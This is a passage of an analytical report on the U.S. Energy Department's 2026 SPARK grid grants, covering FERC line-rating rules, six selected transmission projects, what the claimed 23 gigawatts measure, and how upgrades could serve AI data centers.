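| Grid operator | Start of ambient-adjusted ratings |
|---|---|
| PJM | In use since March 4, 2026 |
| Southwest Power Pool | Planned for September 1, 2026 |
| ISO New England | Planned for December 15, 2026 |
| California ISO | Planned for December 17, 2026 |
| Midcontinent ISO (MISO) | Full compliance by the end of 2028 |
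| New York ISO | No later than December 31, 2028 |

The seventh regional operator, ERCOT in Texas, is largely outside FERC's authority. New York's operator asked for more time to upgrade hardware and software (FERC, 2024). California's operator wanted to coordinate the change with two large market projects (FERC, 2025). In a FERC concurrence, a commissioner who supported MISO's extension agreed that the delays were industry-wide and beyond MISO's control. These reasons are plausible, but customers in New York and much of the Midwest may wait more than three years past the deadline for a fairly simple adjustment.

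A rule on dynamic ratings is further off. In June 2024, FERC issued an advance notice, *Implementation of Dynamic Line Ratings* (2024), in which it asked whether ratings should include sunlight and how to identify the lines where wind would help most. State regulators, consumers and technology companies wanted a mandate, but RTO Insider reports that FERC received mixed advice on how quickly to act. By late 2026, FERC had not taken the next step, a formal proposal.

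FERC has instead pushed grid operators to study these technologies. In June 2026 it ordered six operators to justify or revise their rules for large customers, listing "consideration of alternative transmission technologies" among the issues. At a Senate hearing in July, FERC's chair, Laura Swett, argued that the law prevents the commission from going much further. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Questions FERC Commissioners on Advanced Transmission Technologies* (2026) records her personal view that grid-enhancing technologies count as transmission facilities, which FERC generally cannot order anyone to build. That argument seems stronger for flow-control devices than for line ratings, because FERC already specifies in Order 881 how owners must calculate ratings.

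FERC can still offer incentives, and Swett said it was considering them, according to Utility Dive's *FERC eyes ‘grid-enhancing technology’ incentives* (2026). A Senate bill, the Advancing Grid-Enhancing Technologies Act, would require FERC to let investors in the technologies keep part of the savings. A subcommittee took testimony on the bill in April, according to Hill Heat's *Testimony on Bills on the National Electric Grid* (2026). If PPL really saved $23 million a year, a tenth would be $2.3 million, close to what the $50 million rebuild would have earned in its first year. Regulators would first have to agree on how much congestion there would have been without the sensors.

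## The selected projects

SPARK's selections range from $13.7 million for weather-based line ratings in three southern states to $250 million each for two projects to link regional grids. DOE, the recipients and local news outlets have identified six of the 31 projects. DOE plans to give these six about $702 million, or 37% of the program's federal money. That leaves about $1.2 billion for the other 25, an average of $48 million each.

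| Recipient or project | States | Federal money | Total cost | Main work | Miles | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Energy Office, with Xcel Energy | Colorado, Texas | $250 million | $1.2 billion | Stronger link between the two states | 28 | – |
| Three Corners Connector | Colorado, Oklahoma | $250 million | At least $500 million | New direct-current line | 300 | – |
| Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | Tennessee, Alabama, North Carolina | $79.8 million | $159.7 million | Advanced conductors and grid-management technology | 125 | 1,900 MW |
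| PPL, Montour project | Pennsylvania | $71.5 million | At least $143 million | Advanced conductors | – | – |
| Pitch Aeronautics, with Ameren and Farmington | Missouri, Illinois, New Mexico | $37.0 million | $75.6 million | Sensors, and new wire on two line segments | – | More than double on the two segments |
| Entergy | Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi | $13.7 million | At least $27.4 million | Dynamic line ratings | – | – |

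Dashes mark unknown figures. The "at least" totals assume that the recipient pays half, the minimum for these projects.

### Colorado's link to Texas

The Colorado Energy Office, a state agency, won one of the two largest grants, which is the maximum SPARK's rules allow. Its partner is a subsidiary of Xcel Energy, which owns utilities in Colorado and Texas. BizWest's *Colorado picked for $250M to strengthen electric grid* (2026) describes the project as strengthening a key connection between the two states to meet growing demand, improve reliability and give Colorado more access to cheaper power.

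Jaffe (2026) reports in *Cash from feds will spark $1.2B electric transmission project in eastern Colorado* that the project is 28 miles long and that customers will pay most of the cost. The $1.2 billion budget works out to about $43 million per mile. The new 230-kilovolt line in White's comparison cost $6.4 million per mile, so wires and towers can't account for most of Xcel's budget.

Converter stations probably explain the project's cost. The eastern and western halves of the American grid don't run in step, so ordinary alternating-current lines can't join them. Power has to pass through converter stations, which turn it into direct current and back. Most of Colorado is on the western grid, while Xcel's Texas customers are on the eastern one. A similar project in Wyoming, which DOE is supporting with a loan, costs about $38 million per mile.

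### TVA's 125 miles of new wire

TVA, a federally owned power company, has the most clearly documented reconductoring project. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Backs Major Grid Expansion Across Eight States to Strengthen Reliability* (2026), TVA plans to upgrade about 125 miles of existing line with advanced conductors and grid-management technology. DOE reports only the combined federal funding for two TVA grants, $329.8 million. Subtracting the other grant of $250 million leaves $79.8 million for the SPARK project, almost exactly half the project's cost.

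The project costs about $1.3 million per mile, between PPL's 2022 estimates of $0.5 million for new wires and $2–3 million for a full rebuild. It would add 1,900 megawatts of capacity at about $84,000 per megawatt, compared with an average of about $228,000 for all 31 projects.

As a federal company, TVA is an unusual recipient of a federal grant. The Department of Energy's *Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring* (2026), the funding notice for SPARK, records a change DOE made during the competition to clarify how its limits on participants applied to TVA. TVA covers its costs by selling electricity, so its customers would pay for the half of the project that the grant doesn't cover.

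### PPL's Montour project

PPL Electric Utilities' $71.5 million grant is for its Montour Grid Resilience and Advanced Reconductoring Project. PPL is too large for the small-utility terms, so it must pay at least as much as DOE, which brings the project's total cost to at least $143 million.

That sum would cover nearly 290 miles at PPL's 2022 price for new wires, or about 50 to 70 miles at its price for a rebuild. Advanced conductors cost more than standard wire, and prices have risen since 2022, but the budget still seems larger than PPL would need just to hang new wire on old towers. The project will probably also include new substation equipment or some new towers.

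### Sensors and new wire for Ameren

Pitch Aeronautics leads a project for which it would supply sensors and software. The power lines belong to Ameren's utilities in Missouri and Illinois and to the electric utility in Farmington, New Mexico, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Department of Energy Selects Pitch Aeronautics for Grid Upgrade Plan* (2026). The application is for $37,034,911 from DOE, or 49% of the $75,565,842 total.

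Pitch would set up dynamic line ratings, and Ameren would replace the wires on two high-voltage segments. Ameren expects the limits on those segments to more than double in any weather. The combination fits SPARK's Smart Grid rules, which don't allow new wires alone.

The new wires' extra capacity would be available on a hot, still afternoon, unlike the extra capacity from the sensors. A doubling is more than the 65–75% increase that utilities usually get from advanced conductors, possibly because the old wire on those segments is unusually thin, as it was on NV Energy's line near Reno.

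Ameren hasn't estimated how much its customers might save. Shawn Schukar, who heads its transmission business, said the technology can make better use of existing lines but does not remove the need for new ones.

### Dynamic ratings for Entergy

Entergy's grant is the smallest of the six. WBRZ's *Entergy gets $13.7M federal grant to boost grid capacity* (2026) reports that the money is for improving power delivery across Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Entergy announced its selection on September 30, six days after DOE announced the program's totals.

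PPL budgeted less than $1 million for dynamic ratings on its first three circuits. At that price, the $27.4 million minimum cost of Entergy's project would cover more than 80 circuits. Entergy may instead spend much of the money on software and control-room systems, but either way the project looks like a broad rollout rather than a small trial.

The benefit to customers depends partly on MISO, which operates the grid for Entergy and Ameren. MISO has until the end of 2028 to fully adopt even temperature-based ratings. This won't necessarily delay every project, because Great River Energy, in the same region, already uses dynamic ratings.

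### The Three Corners Connector

This project is a new line, so it doesn't fit the usual description of SPARK. *Developing America's Next-Generation Energy Infrastructure*, an unofficial copy of the project's website, describes a 300-mile direct-current line of up to 525 kilovolts between Pueblo, Colorado, and Guymon, Oklahoma. It would join the eastern and western grids and could carry power in either direction. The developer had a proposed route but was still planning the line and expected final approvals in 2026.

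The project is almost certainly one of the original 31 SPARK selections, although news reports from October made it look like a later addition. Bennett-Steele (2026) reported the $250 million in *Oklahoma to get millions in federal funding for planned electricity transmission project* on September 24, the day DOE announced the selections. The October coverage, including Pattanaik's story, followed the developer's own press release, which Enerdata's *Three Corners Connector (US) secures potential federal support* (2026) dates to October 8.

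Three Corners, a new 300-mile line, doesn't quite match the U.S. Department of Energy's (DOE) description of the program. When DOE announced the selections, Assistant Secretary Catherine Jereza said the projects would maximize the capacity of existing lines. The 1,500 miles in the announcement are lines that recipients will rewire or rebuild, so that total presumably excludes Three Corners.

The project fits SPARK's Grid Innovation category. According to its SPARK page, the Department of Energy gives priority in that category to large projects that increase transfer capability between planning regions. The page lists no requirement for an existing line. Because the applicant must be public, the recipient is likely to be a state or local body in Oklahoma or Colorado, with the developer as its partner.

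GRIP's second round also offers a precedent. DOE selected the North Plains Connector, a new line between Montana and North Dakota, for $700 million, according to RTO Insider's *DOE Announces $2.2B in Grid Resilience, Innovation Awards*. SPARK has a new name and emphasis, but it keeps a GRIP budget category that suits long new lines.

New lines between the two grids also do well on DOE's preferred measure, the percentage gain in transfer capacity, because the existing links are so small. The DOE-funded projects could increase East-West transfer capacity by 440% (Howland, 2026, *DOE-funded transmission projects could boost East-West transfer capacity 440%*), a larger gain than reconductoring can produce.

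The main problem is time, because SPARK projects can last at most four years and Three Corners still needs its remaining approvals before construction can start. DOE said it prioritized projects that recipients could carry out quickly.

### How the money is spread

Among the six projects, most of the money goes to the two links between regions:

| Main work | Projects | Federal money | Share of the six projects' federal money |
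|---|---|---|---|
| Links between regional grids | 2 | $500 million | 71% |
| New wire on existing lines | 2 | $151 million | 22% |
| Sensors and software, with some new wire | 2 | $51 million | 7% |

These shares overstate the importance of regional links in the whole program, because large grants get more press coverage. But the two links alone account for 26% of SPARK's $1.9 billion. Probably only a small share of the money goes to sensors and software, even though they will cover most of the miles.

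DOE planned to spend $862 million on Grid Innovation. If it kept to that budget, $362 million remains after the two largest grants, enough for two or three more at the $100 million minimum. The AP counted four state agencies among the recipients, so a few state-led projects may receive 45% of SPARK's federal money. The other projects would then average less than $40 million.

This also affects how to interpret the overall federal share of 36%. TVA and the Pitch group are asking DOE to cover about half of their costs, close to the maximum, while the grant to Colorado covers only 21%. The federal share varied similarly in GRIP's second round, at 51% for Grid Resilience projects and 43% for Smart Grid, but only about 22% for Grid Innovation (Department of Energy, 2024). A few very large projects may therefore explain SPARK's low average. If Three Corners accounts for $1.3 billion of the $5.25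 billion total, the remaining 29 recipients are paying only about half of their costs.

Private companies own, or would own, most of the lines. State agencies may hold the two largest grants, but Xcel and the developer of Three Corners would build those projects. Their projects and those of PPL, Entergy and the Pitch group account for nearly 90% of the six projects' federal money, and TVA's accounts for the rest. The AP reported that SPARK's recipients also include cooperatives, but none are in the table.

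The six projects are in 13 of SPARK's 26 states, counting Texas. Ten of them voted for Trump in 2024. Colorado, Illinois and New Mexico voted for Harris and have two Democratic senators each, like the states that lost grants in October 2025. Their inclusion suggests DOE did not apply the same political test to SPARK. But each of the three shares its project with at least one state that voted for Trump, and six projects are too few to rule out a preference.

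### Other grid funding from autumn 2026

DOE announced several other grants and loans for the grid in the weeks after the SPARK selections. They are easy to confuse with SPARK, especially since some support similar work.

| Announced | Recipient | Federal money | Type of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 13 | TVA, for 84 projects in eight states | $250 million | Grant from GRIP's second round |
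| October 20 | States, territories and tribes | $967 million | Formula grants |
| November | Wyoming Intertie | Up to $2.8 billion | Conditional loan |

TVA's October grant is the easiest to confuse with SPARK, because DOE's release on it also covers TVA's SPARK project. The grant supports transmission and local distribution lines, with $331 million from TVA and its partners, and is expected to add 2.5 gigawatts. It is separate from the SPARK project, so its gain does not count toward SPARK's 23 gigawatts.

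The Biden administration had already selected the TVA project in 2024. DOE's October release doesn't mention this, and it quotes Deputy Secretary James Danly blaming the previous administration for leaving the grid "less robust than it should be". About two years after the 2024 selection, DOE still said the final funding, scope and schedule were subject to signed agreements. SPARK's recipients could face similar delays, though DOE hopes to get from selection to award in four months or less.

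The $967 million announced a week later is distributed by formula rather than by competition. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Investments to Strengthen America's Power Grid* (2026) says each state, territory and tribe can look up its allocation. KSL's *Utah receives $11M from Department of Energy for grid infrastructure projects* probably describes Utah's share of this money.

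The Wyoming Intertie is more like Three Corners than like the rest of SPARK. *DOE Offers $2.8B Conditional Loan for 1.8-GW Wyoming Link* (Patel, 2026) describes a proposed 106-mile line between the eastern and western grids. *Feds back $4B project to connect eastern and western electricity grids* (Bleizeffer, 2026) places it between Platte and Carbon counties. The Energy Department's conditional loan could cover about 70% of the cost, a much larger share than SPARK would pay, but the developer would have to repay it.

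### Would the projects have gone ahead without SPARK?

DOE justifies the grants mainly by saying they speed up projects the recipients were already considering. Howland's story on the selections reports that DOE expects the projects to come online in "record time". DOE has not said when each recipient would have built its project without the grant, which one would need to know to check that claim.

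The need for a grant probably varies a lot among the six.

**Three Corners** has the strongest case for a grant because its independent developer must first find lenders and buyers for the line's capacity, while Xcel can ask regulators to let it bill its customers for a new link. A $250 million grant could make that search much easier. However, the developer was planning the line before SPARK. The Department of Energy's *Transmission Siting and Economic Development Grants Program* lists $9.5 million for communities along the route in Colorado and $50 million for Oklahoma.

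**Colorado's link to Texas** is harder to judge. Jaffe's headline credits the federal money with starting the project. The grant would reduce what Xcel's customers have to pay from $1.2 billion to $950 million, which could help win over regulators and the public. But Xcel would normally earn a return on its own investment, so it already had a reason to build.

**PPL** expects its peak demand could quintuple by 2032, so it has strong reasons to add capacity even without a grant. The grant may affect what PPL builds more than whether it builds, because advanced conductors cost more than twice as much as standard wire and are easier to justify when DOE pays up to half the cost.

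**Ameren** had begun using dynamic ratings before the grant was announced. A photograph with Howland's story, published on the morning of the announcement, shows Ameren workers installing sensors from Heimdall Power, which also supplies Great River Energy. SPARK may extend that work to many more lines, but the grant may matter more for the two rewired segments and for Farmington, a much smaller utility.

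**Entergy** could easily afford $13.7 million without a grant. The money may help most with the initial work in the control room.

**TVA** is the hardest to assess because the public figures include little about its earlier plans for those 125 miles. A grant covering half the cost could lead TVA to give the project higher priority. But a grant can also delay work if the recipient waits for a signed agreement before spending, and TVA's experience with GRIP's second round shows that this wait can be long.

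Utilities are doing a lot of similar work without SPARK. Even if the $15 billion of projects that Industrial Info Resources is tracking includes all of SPARK's $5.25 billion, about two-thirds of the work is going ahead outside the program. Some of it has other federal support. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors* lists a $1.6 billion loan guarantee that helps AEP rewire and rebuild nearly 5,000 miles of line, more than three times SPARK's mileage. AEP has to repay the loan, so taxpayers lose money only if it defaults.

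This suggests that cheap loans would be enough for many large utilities, and that grants matter more for small utilities and for lines that cross several companies' territories. It doesn't prove that SPARK's recipients would have built the same projects without grants. Utilities tend to start with the lines where new wire pays off fastest, and a grant can make it worthwhile to upgrade the lines where it pays off more slowly.

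The applicants that DOE turned down could eventually provide better evidence of the grants' effect. If most of them build their projects by 2030 without SPARK money, the grants will mostly have shifted costs from electricity customers to taxpayers. If most of those projects stall, DOE will have a much stronger case that the capacity it funded would not have been built otherwise.

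## What the 23 gigawatts measure

DOE has not explained how it counted the 23 gigawatts, and "capacity" can mean three different things, so it is unclear exactly what the figure measures.

- **Generating capacity** is the most power that plants can produce. A new 500-megawatt gas plant adds 500 megawatts.
- **Line capacity**, or a line's rating, is the most power that one line may carry. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2682*, a bill on grid-enhancing technologies and reconductoring, uses the word this way. So does Ameren in its estimate for the two segments it plans to rewire.
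- **Transfer capacity** is the most power that a network can move between two areas. The 440% gain between the eastern and western grids that Howland reported is an example. The existing links carry only about 1.3 gigawatts, so even that increase would come to less than 6 gigawatts.

SPARK adds little or no generating capacity directly, but an upgraded line can let an existing plant produce more if congestion was limiting its output.

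### How DOE and the press describe the figure

The U.S. Department of Energy announced that the projects "will make over 23 gigawatts of additional electricity capacity available". "Electricity capacity" could easily be mistaken for power plants, but Assistant Secretary Jereza used the clearer term "grid capacity" in the same release. In March, the department had said that SPARK's technologies "expand transfer capability", its term for transfer capacity.

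Some of the press coverage made the figure sound more like power generation. In their early story, Levy and Daly wrote that the projects "are expected to produce" the 23 gigawatts, which they called enough for 16 million homes. Enerdata used the phrase "unlock 23 GW of power" in its headline, but Howland referred only to "grid capacity".

The Ohio governor's office went further when it announced a SPARK project in the state, in addition to the six described earlier. *DeWine Announces $273 Million U.S. DOE Grant to Upgrade Ohio's Electric Grid* (2026) says the upgrades can add "the equivalent of 5,820 megawatts" and displace the need for more power plants or transmission lines. They can displace a power plant only if another plant has output to spare and the upgraded lines can deliver it.

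### How applicants had to count their gains

Applicants had to state their project's gain in transfer capacity, but the Department of Energy left several choices to them in the funding notice:

- **The path.** Applicants choose the two areas between which they measure the transfer.
- **The conditions.** The notice sets no common season, hour or weather, although dynamic ratings depend on all three.
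- **The starting point.** The baseline can be a fixed seasonal rating or one that already follows air temperature.
- **Failures.** The notice doesn't specify whether the figure must hold after the loss of a line.

DOE also asked about something closer to firm capacity. Its *SPARK Informational Webinar* says concept papers were to cover a project's ability to improve delivered power "during critical hours", but only "if applicable". A national total of those answers would be more useful than the 23 gigawatts because it would show how much the upgrades help when the grid is short of power.

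As of early December 2026, DOE does not appear to have published how it calculated its total. The simplest method would be to add up the gains that the 31 applicants claimed. Every applicant had to submit a one-page summary and two slides for public release, so DOE could publish some project details without exposing trade secrets. DOE also plans to collect data from recipients to evaluate the projects' benefits, and measured gains could eventually replace the forecasts.

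### Why gains on separate lines do not simply add up

The earlier three-point network shows how much the choice of measure matters. A sends power to C. Two-thirds of it takes the direct line and one-third goes through B. The direct line can carry 100 megawatts, and each of the other two can carry 80.

| Upgrade | Line ratings added | Most A can send with all lines working | Most A can send under the N-1 rule |
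|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 150 MW | 80 MW |
| A–C from 100 to 200 MW | 100 MW | 240 MW | 80 MW |
| A–B from 80 to 180 MW | 100 MW | 150 MW | 80 MW |
| A–B and B–C from 80 to 100 MW each | 40 MW | 150 MW | 100 MW |
| A–C to 200 MW, A–B and B–C to 100 MW each | 140 MW | 300 MW | 100 MW |

Adding 100 megawatts of capacity to the direct line raises the transfer by 90 megawatts, from 150 to 240, at which point the lines through B are full. Adding the same 100 megawatts to A–B alone does not raise the transfer.

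Upgrades can also add more capacity together than they do separately. With all lines working, the A–C upgrade alone adds 90 megawatts and the smaller upgrade to both lines through B alone adds none, but together they add 150. Adding up gains calculated one project at a time can therefore understate the total as well as overstate it.

The ranking reverses in the last column, which allows for the loss of any one line and assumes no higher emergency ratings. If the direct line fails, all the power has to go through B, so upgrading the direct line doesn't help. Adding 40 megawatts to the two lines through B raises the limit by 20 megawatts. The owner of the direct line could truthfully report its upgrade as a gain of 100 megawatts, 90 megawatts or nothing.

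Adding transfer gains from different places can also count the same power twice. Suppose one project lets one more gigawatt flow from Ohio into Pennsylvania, and another lets one more gigawatt flow from Pennsylvania into New Jersey. The gains add up to 2 gigawatts, but a gigawatt sent from Ohio to New Jersey uses both, so New Jersey would get only one more gigawatt.

Added capacity is easier to count for direct-current links such as the Three Corners Connector. Converter stations control how much power flows over these links, so a new link adds transfer capacity close to its rating, provided the grids at both ends can handle the flow.

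### What the total may contain

A rough calculation suggests that DOE's 23 gigawatts isn't simply the sum of the capacity gains on every line. Suppose the average upgraded line is 20 miles long and can carry 408 megawatts, like the 230-kilovolt Drake line in the earlier examples. The 1,500 miles of rewired or rebuilt line would then be 75 lines, and a 65% gain on each would add about 20 gigawatts. The 21,000 miles with grid-enhancing technologies would be 1,050 lines, and a 25% gain on each would add another 107 gigawatts. The total would be about 127 gigawatts, more than five times DOE's figure.

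These assumptions are crude. Many of the lines may have lower voltages, and flow-control devices redirect power without raising any line's rating. But even half that total would far exceed 23 gigawatts. DOE may have used transfer gains, as the funding notice required, or counted only part of the gain from sensors and software.

However, TVA's project would add 1,900 megawatts from 125 miles of line, or about 15 megawatts per mile. At that rate, the 1,500 miles of rewired or rebuilt line would account for nearly all 23 gigawatts, leaving almost nothing for the other 21,000 miles or for new links between regions. The expected gains per mile on other projects must therefore be much smaller, or the applicants counted in different ways.

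Ohio's claim is also large for the money involved. If DOE counts all 5,820 megawatts, Ohio provides about a quarter of the national total for about 5% of the spending. The $273 million is probably the project's total cost, although the governor's office describes it as the grant. SPARK limits awards to $250 million, and the release lists $137 million for the state's utility commission. That is almost exactly half of $273 million, and half is the largest share DOE would normally pay.

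The Scioto Post reports that Ohio's application covers advanced conductors, power flow control and dynamic line ratings. Without a breakdown of the 5,820 megawatts by technology, people outside the project can't tell how much of it depends on the weather.

### The comparison with 16 million homes

Dividing 23 gigawatts among 16 million homes gives each about 1.44 kilowatts, or about 12,600 kilowatt-hours over a year. The average household uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or 1.2 kilowatts, according to recent figures from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). At that rate, 23 gigawatts would cover about 19 million homes, so the AP's figure of 16 million is not inflated.

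A home's power use rises and falls around its average. On a hot afternoon, a central air conditioner alone can draw 3 kilowatts. If the average home drew 4 kilowatts in such an hour, 23 gigawatts would cover fewer than 6 million homes. Dynamic ratings may add the least capacity in those hours, when the grid needs it most.

Lines also can't serve homes without power plants to feed them. If both plants in the earlier West and East example were already running at full output, a bigger line would not power any more homes. The 16 million homes would need 23 gigawatts of generation available at the right time, and upgraded lines in the right places to deliver it.

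### Beside national peak demand

Demand in the 48 contiguous states peaked at about 759 gigawatts in July 2025, according to EIA's hourly data. SPARK's 23 gigawatts equal about 3% of that, but this doesn't mean the country could meet 3% more demand. Peak demand is what all customers use at one moment, while the 23 gigawatts may include gains that occur at different times or count the same power twice if it flows through two upgrades.

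The 3% figure can also understate the value of the upgrades. Most lines are not full, so the country doesn't need more capacity everywhere. Adding a few hundred megawatts on a congested path can be more useful than adding several gigawatts across lines that already have spare capacity.

### Cost per kilowatt

Dividing SPARK's total cost by 23 gigawatts gives about $228 per kilowatt, of which DOE would pay $83. The same calculation for two SPARK projects and an earlier batch of grants gives very different results:

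| | Capacity claimed | Total cost | Total cost per kilowatt | Federal money per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK, all 31 projects | 23 GW | $5.25 billion | $228 | $83 |
| TVA | 1.9 GW | $159.7 million | $84 | $42 |
| Ohio, if $273 million is the total cost | 5.82 GW | $273 million | $47 | $24 |
| GRIP selections of October 2024 | 7.5 GW | $4.2 billion | $560 | About $265 |

The average combines very different kinds of capacity. A $250,000 dynamic line rating system that raised a 408-megawatt line's limit by 25% would cost about $2.50 per added kilowatt, but the added capacity would disappear in some hours. New wire costs far more per kilowatt but adds capacity in every hour.

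Where the other end of the line has no spare generation, customers would have to pay for both the line and a power plant, so SPARK's $228 per kilowatt is not directly comparable with the cost of a plant. Developers have recently reported costs of about $2,000 per kilowatt or more for new gas plants, roughly nine times the SPARK figure.

A fairer comparison is with the gas plants that the same money could buy. At $2,000 per kilowatt, $5.25 billion would pay for about 2.6 gigawatts. SPARK would match that if its upgrades let existing plants deliver an extra 2.6 gigawatts, about 11% of the amount DOE claims, when customers most need it. The program could therefore be good value even if its effect at peak is far below 23 gigawatts, though it could be poor value if the upgraded lines lead to areas with no power to spare.

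The October 2024 selections were part of GRIP's second round. Utility Dive reports that DOE selected 38 projects to receive nearly $2 billion and expected them to add more than 7.5 gigawatts of transmission capacity. The 23 gigawatts claimed for SPARK is about three times as much, for slightly less federal money.

This doesn't show that SPARK is three times as effective, because much of the earlier money had other purposes. One 2024 grant gave GridUnity $50 million to speed up the process of connecting to the grid. Another gave two cooperatives $117 million for extra connections to substations in Illinois and Indiana that face more outages from extreme weather. Projects like these can be worthwhile without adding much transfer capacity. The closest match to SPARK was a $160 million grant to Georgia Power for new wires, dynamic ratings and other grid-enhancing technologies.

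## How added grid capacity can reach AI data centers

A SPARK upgrade can help an AI data center get electricity sooner if the delay comes from a power line with no spare capacity. Many data centers are delayed for other reasons, such as a missing transformer or a zoning dispute.

### What DOE's documents say about AI

The Department of Energy (DOE) subtitles its *Speed to Power* web page "Accelerating Large-scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race". In late 2025, DOE asked the public which large projects were ready to build, where demand was growing and what was slowing construction. It used the answers to inform the SPARK competition. In February 2026, while announcing a smaller grid program, Assistant Secretary Jereza linked rising electricity demand to data centers and manufacturing, according to DOE.

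Under SPARK's rules, the Grid Innovation category favors transmission for new large loads. The Department of Energy also asked applicants in that category for ways to speed up permits and grid connections. They could propose common planning models or agreements between regions on how to share costs.

The U.S. Department of Energy named no data center when it announced the selections. Of the seven projects whose recipients are publicly known, including Ohio's, none appears to have a named data center customer or capacity reserved for one. The closest link is PPL's statement to the AP about data centers opening in its territory.

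Reserving capacity for data centers would also be difficult. Federal rules require transmission owners to offer service on equal terms, so the added capacity on an upgraded line goes to whichever customers are next entitled to it. Those customers could be data centers, a steel mill or a growing suburb.

### How much power data centers may need

Forecasts of data centers' electricity use vary widely, partly because they measure different things. A December 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis, cited in Hoodline's *Feds Drop $1.9B to Turbocharge America's Aging Power Grid* (2026), estimated that data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

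Newer forecasts mostly concern peak demand. In January 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years and attributed most of the growth to data centers. The same month, PJM forecast that its summer peak would rise from about 156 gigawatts to about 222 by 2036. Grid Strategies, a consulting firm, estimated in November 2025 that utilities were planning for about 90 gigawatts of new data center demand by 2030. Market analysts expected closer to 65.

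| Forecast | Published | What it measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | December 2024 | Data centers' share of US electricity in 2028 | 6.7–12% |
| DOE reliability report | July 2025 | New data center demand by 2030 | 50 GW |
| Grid Strategies, from utility plans | November 2025 | New data center demand by 2030 | About 90 GW |
| Grid Strategies, from market analysts | November 2025 | New data center demand by 2030 | About 65 GW |
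| NERC | January 2026 | Ten-year growth in summer peak, all customers | 224 GW |
| PJM | January 2026 | Ten-year growth in PJM's summer peak, all customers | About 66 GW |

Duplicate requests are one reason utilities' figures tend to overstate demand. A developer that needs a single 300-megawatt site may apply to three utilities and build wherever it gets power first. The utilities then have 900 megawatts of requests for 300 megawatts of demand. In Texas, requests from large customers passed 220 gigawatts in late 2025, more than two and a half times the state grid's record demand. Most of those projects will probably never be built there.

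Even real projects often use less power than they request. Developers ask for enough to run every machine at once, plus room for expansion, and the buildings can take years to fill. Market analysts often base their demand estimates on the number of AI chips that manufacturers can supply, which sets an upper limit that a list of power requests lacks.

Connection delays also make demand harder to forecast, according to a NERC warning included in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Data Centers and the US Grid*. A data center that the grid can't serve until 2031 won't add to demand in 2029, even if its developer wants to open by then. If demand turns out lower than forecast, it could be because expected demand was exaggerated or because the grid was too slow to meet it.

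The Energy Information Administration expects that data centers could account for 33% of commercial buildings' electricity use by 2050, according to the same Utility Dive collection. This much longer-range forecast is of little help in deciding which line to upgrade this decade.

### How a data center gets connected

The details differ by utility and region, but most large data centers go through these steps:

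1. **Request.** The developer applies to the local utility, giving the site, the maximum demand and the date it wants power. Many utilities now require a deposit and proof that the developer controls the land.
2. **Study.** Engineers add the data center to a computer model of the grid and test it at times of high demand, including after the loss of a line. They list every line and piece of equipment that would overload. This can take from a few months to more than a year, and engineers may have to repeat the work if another large customer drops out.
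3. **Agreement on upgrades.** The utility and the developer agree on what to build, when power will be available and who pays. Developers usually pay for equipment that serves only their site, while the cost of shared lines is often in dispute.
4. **Construction.** The utility orders transformers and circuit breakers, builds a substation for the site and upgrades the lines on its list.
5. **Energizing.** Crews test the protective equipment and switch on the connection. The data center then increases its demand in stages as it installs more computers.

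The last step has become more complicated because data centers may all switch to backup power at once when a fault briefly lowers the voltage. In July 2024, a fault in northern Virginia caused about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand to leave the grid within moments, which left the grid with too much generation and raised its voltage. Better wires don't solve this problem, since it depends on how the data centers' own equipment responds. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that in November NERC and PJM sent federal regulators separate proposals on such risks.

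### When a higher line limit shortens the wait

An upgrade saves time if the engineers' study would find an overloaded line without it. Suppose the earlier pair of 408-megawatt lines supplies an area where other customers draw up to 300 megawatts. Under the N-1 rule, the pair can carry only 408 megawatts, which leaves room for 108 more. A 200-megawatt data center would exceed the limit by 92 megawatts.

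New wire that carries 65% more would raise the limit to about 673 megawatts if the owner installed it on both lines. The area could then serve the data center with 173 megawatts to spare. If a SPARK project had already paid for that work, the developer would need only its own substation and connection.

The developer may still have to wait for equipment. Wood Mackenzie, a research firm, estimated in 2025 that large power transformers took an average of about 128 weeks to arrive. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Transmission* reports that utilities are rushing to secure contracts as manufacturers' backlogs grow. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association said many supply chains were "approaching a breaking point". SPARK may lengthen the wait slightly, because upgraded lines often need new substation equipment too.

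A security order could make grid equipment harder to get. On August 26, 2026, President Trump gave the energy secretary power to block foreign grid equipment that poses an "undue risk" to national security and to order the removal of equipment already in use. DOE has until December 24 to publish the rules. Manufacturers and utilities broadly support the aim, but many want DOE to judge equipment by what it can do instead of where it was made. Strict limits based on origin could delay both SPARK projects and data centers.

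Local opposition is a separate obstacle. Daly and Levy report that communities across the country are trying to block data centers and that politicians in both parties have criticized them. Rewiring an existing line may avoid a fight over a new transmission route, but the data center still needs permission to build. Rewiring could also add to the opposition if residents think it is mainly for a technology company.

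### SPARK's timetable and the data centers'

A large data center often takes 18 to 24 months to build once its developer has a site and permits. The table below assumes each kind of work starts in January 2027, the last month in which DOE expects to make SPARK awards. The times for sensors and new lines are those given earlier.

| Work | Usual time | Ready by |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors for dynamic line ratings | About 1 year | Early 2028 |
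| Large data center | 1.5–2 years | Mid-2028 to early 2029 |
| New wire on an existing line | 1.5–3 years | Mid-2028 to early 2030 |
| Delivery of a large transformer | About 2.5 years | Mid-2029 |
| SPARK project that uses its full period | 4 years | January 2031 |
| New transmission line | 5–15 years | 2032 to 2042 |

If work on a grid upgrade and a data center starts at the same time, sensors could be working before the data center opens. New wire might be ready when it opens, or a year or more later. PPL's eight data centers that are open or under construction will mostly need power before a four-year project could deliver it, so SPARK's slower upgrades are better suited to later phases and to projects still in planning.

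The table also leaves out the time before construction. A data center developer may spend two years getting land, permits and a grid study. A utility could start upgrading its lines during that time, but it would risk spending money on a customer that never arrives.

### Steady demand and changing line limits

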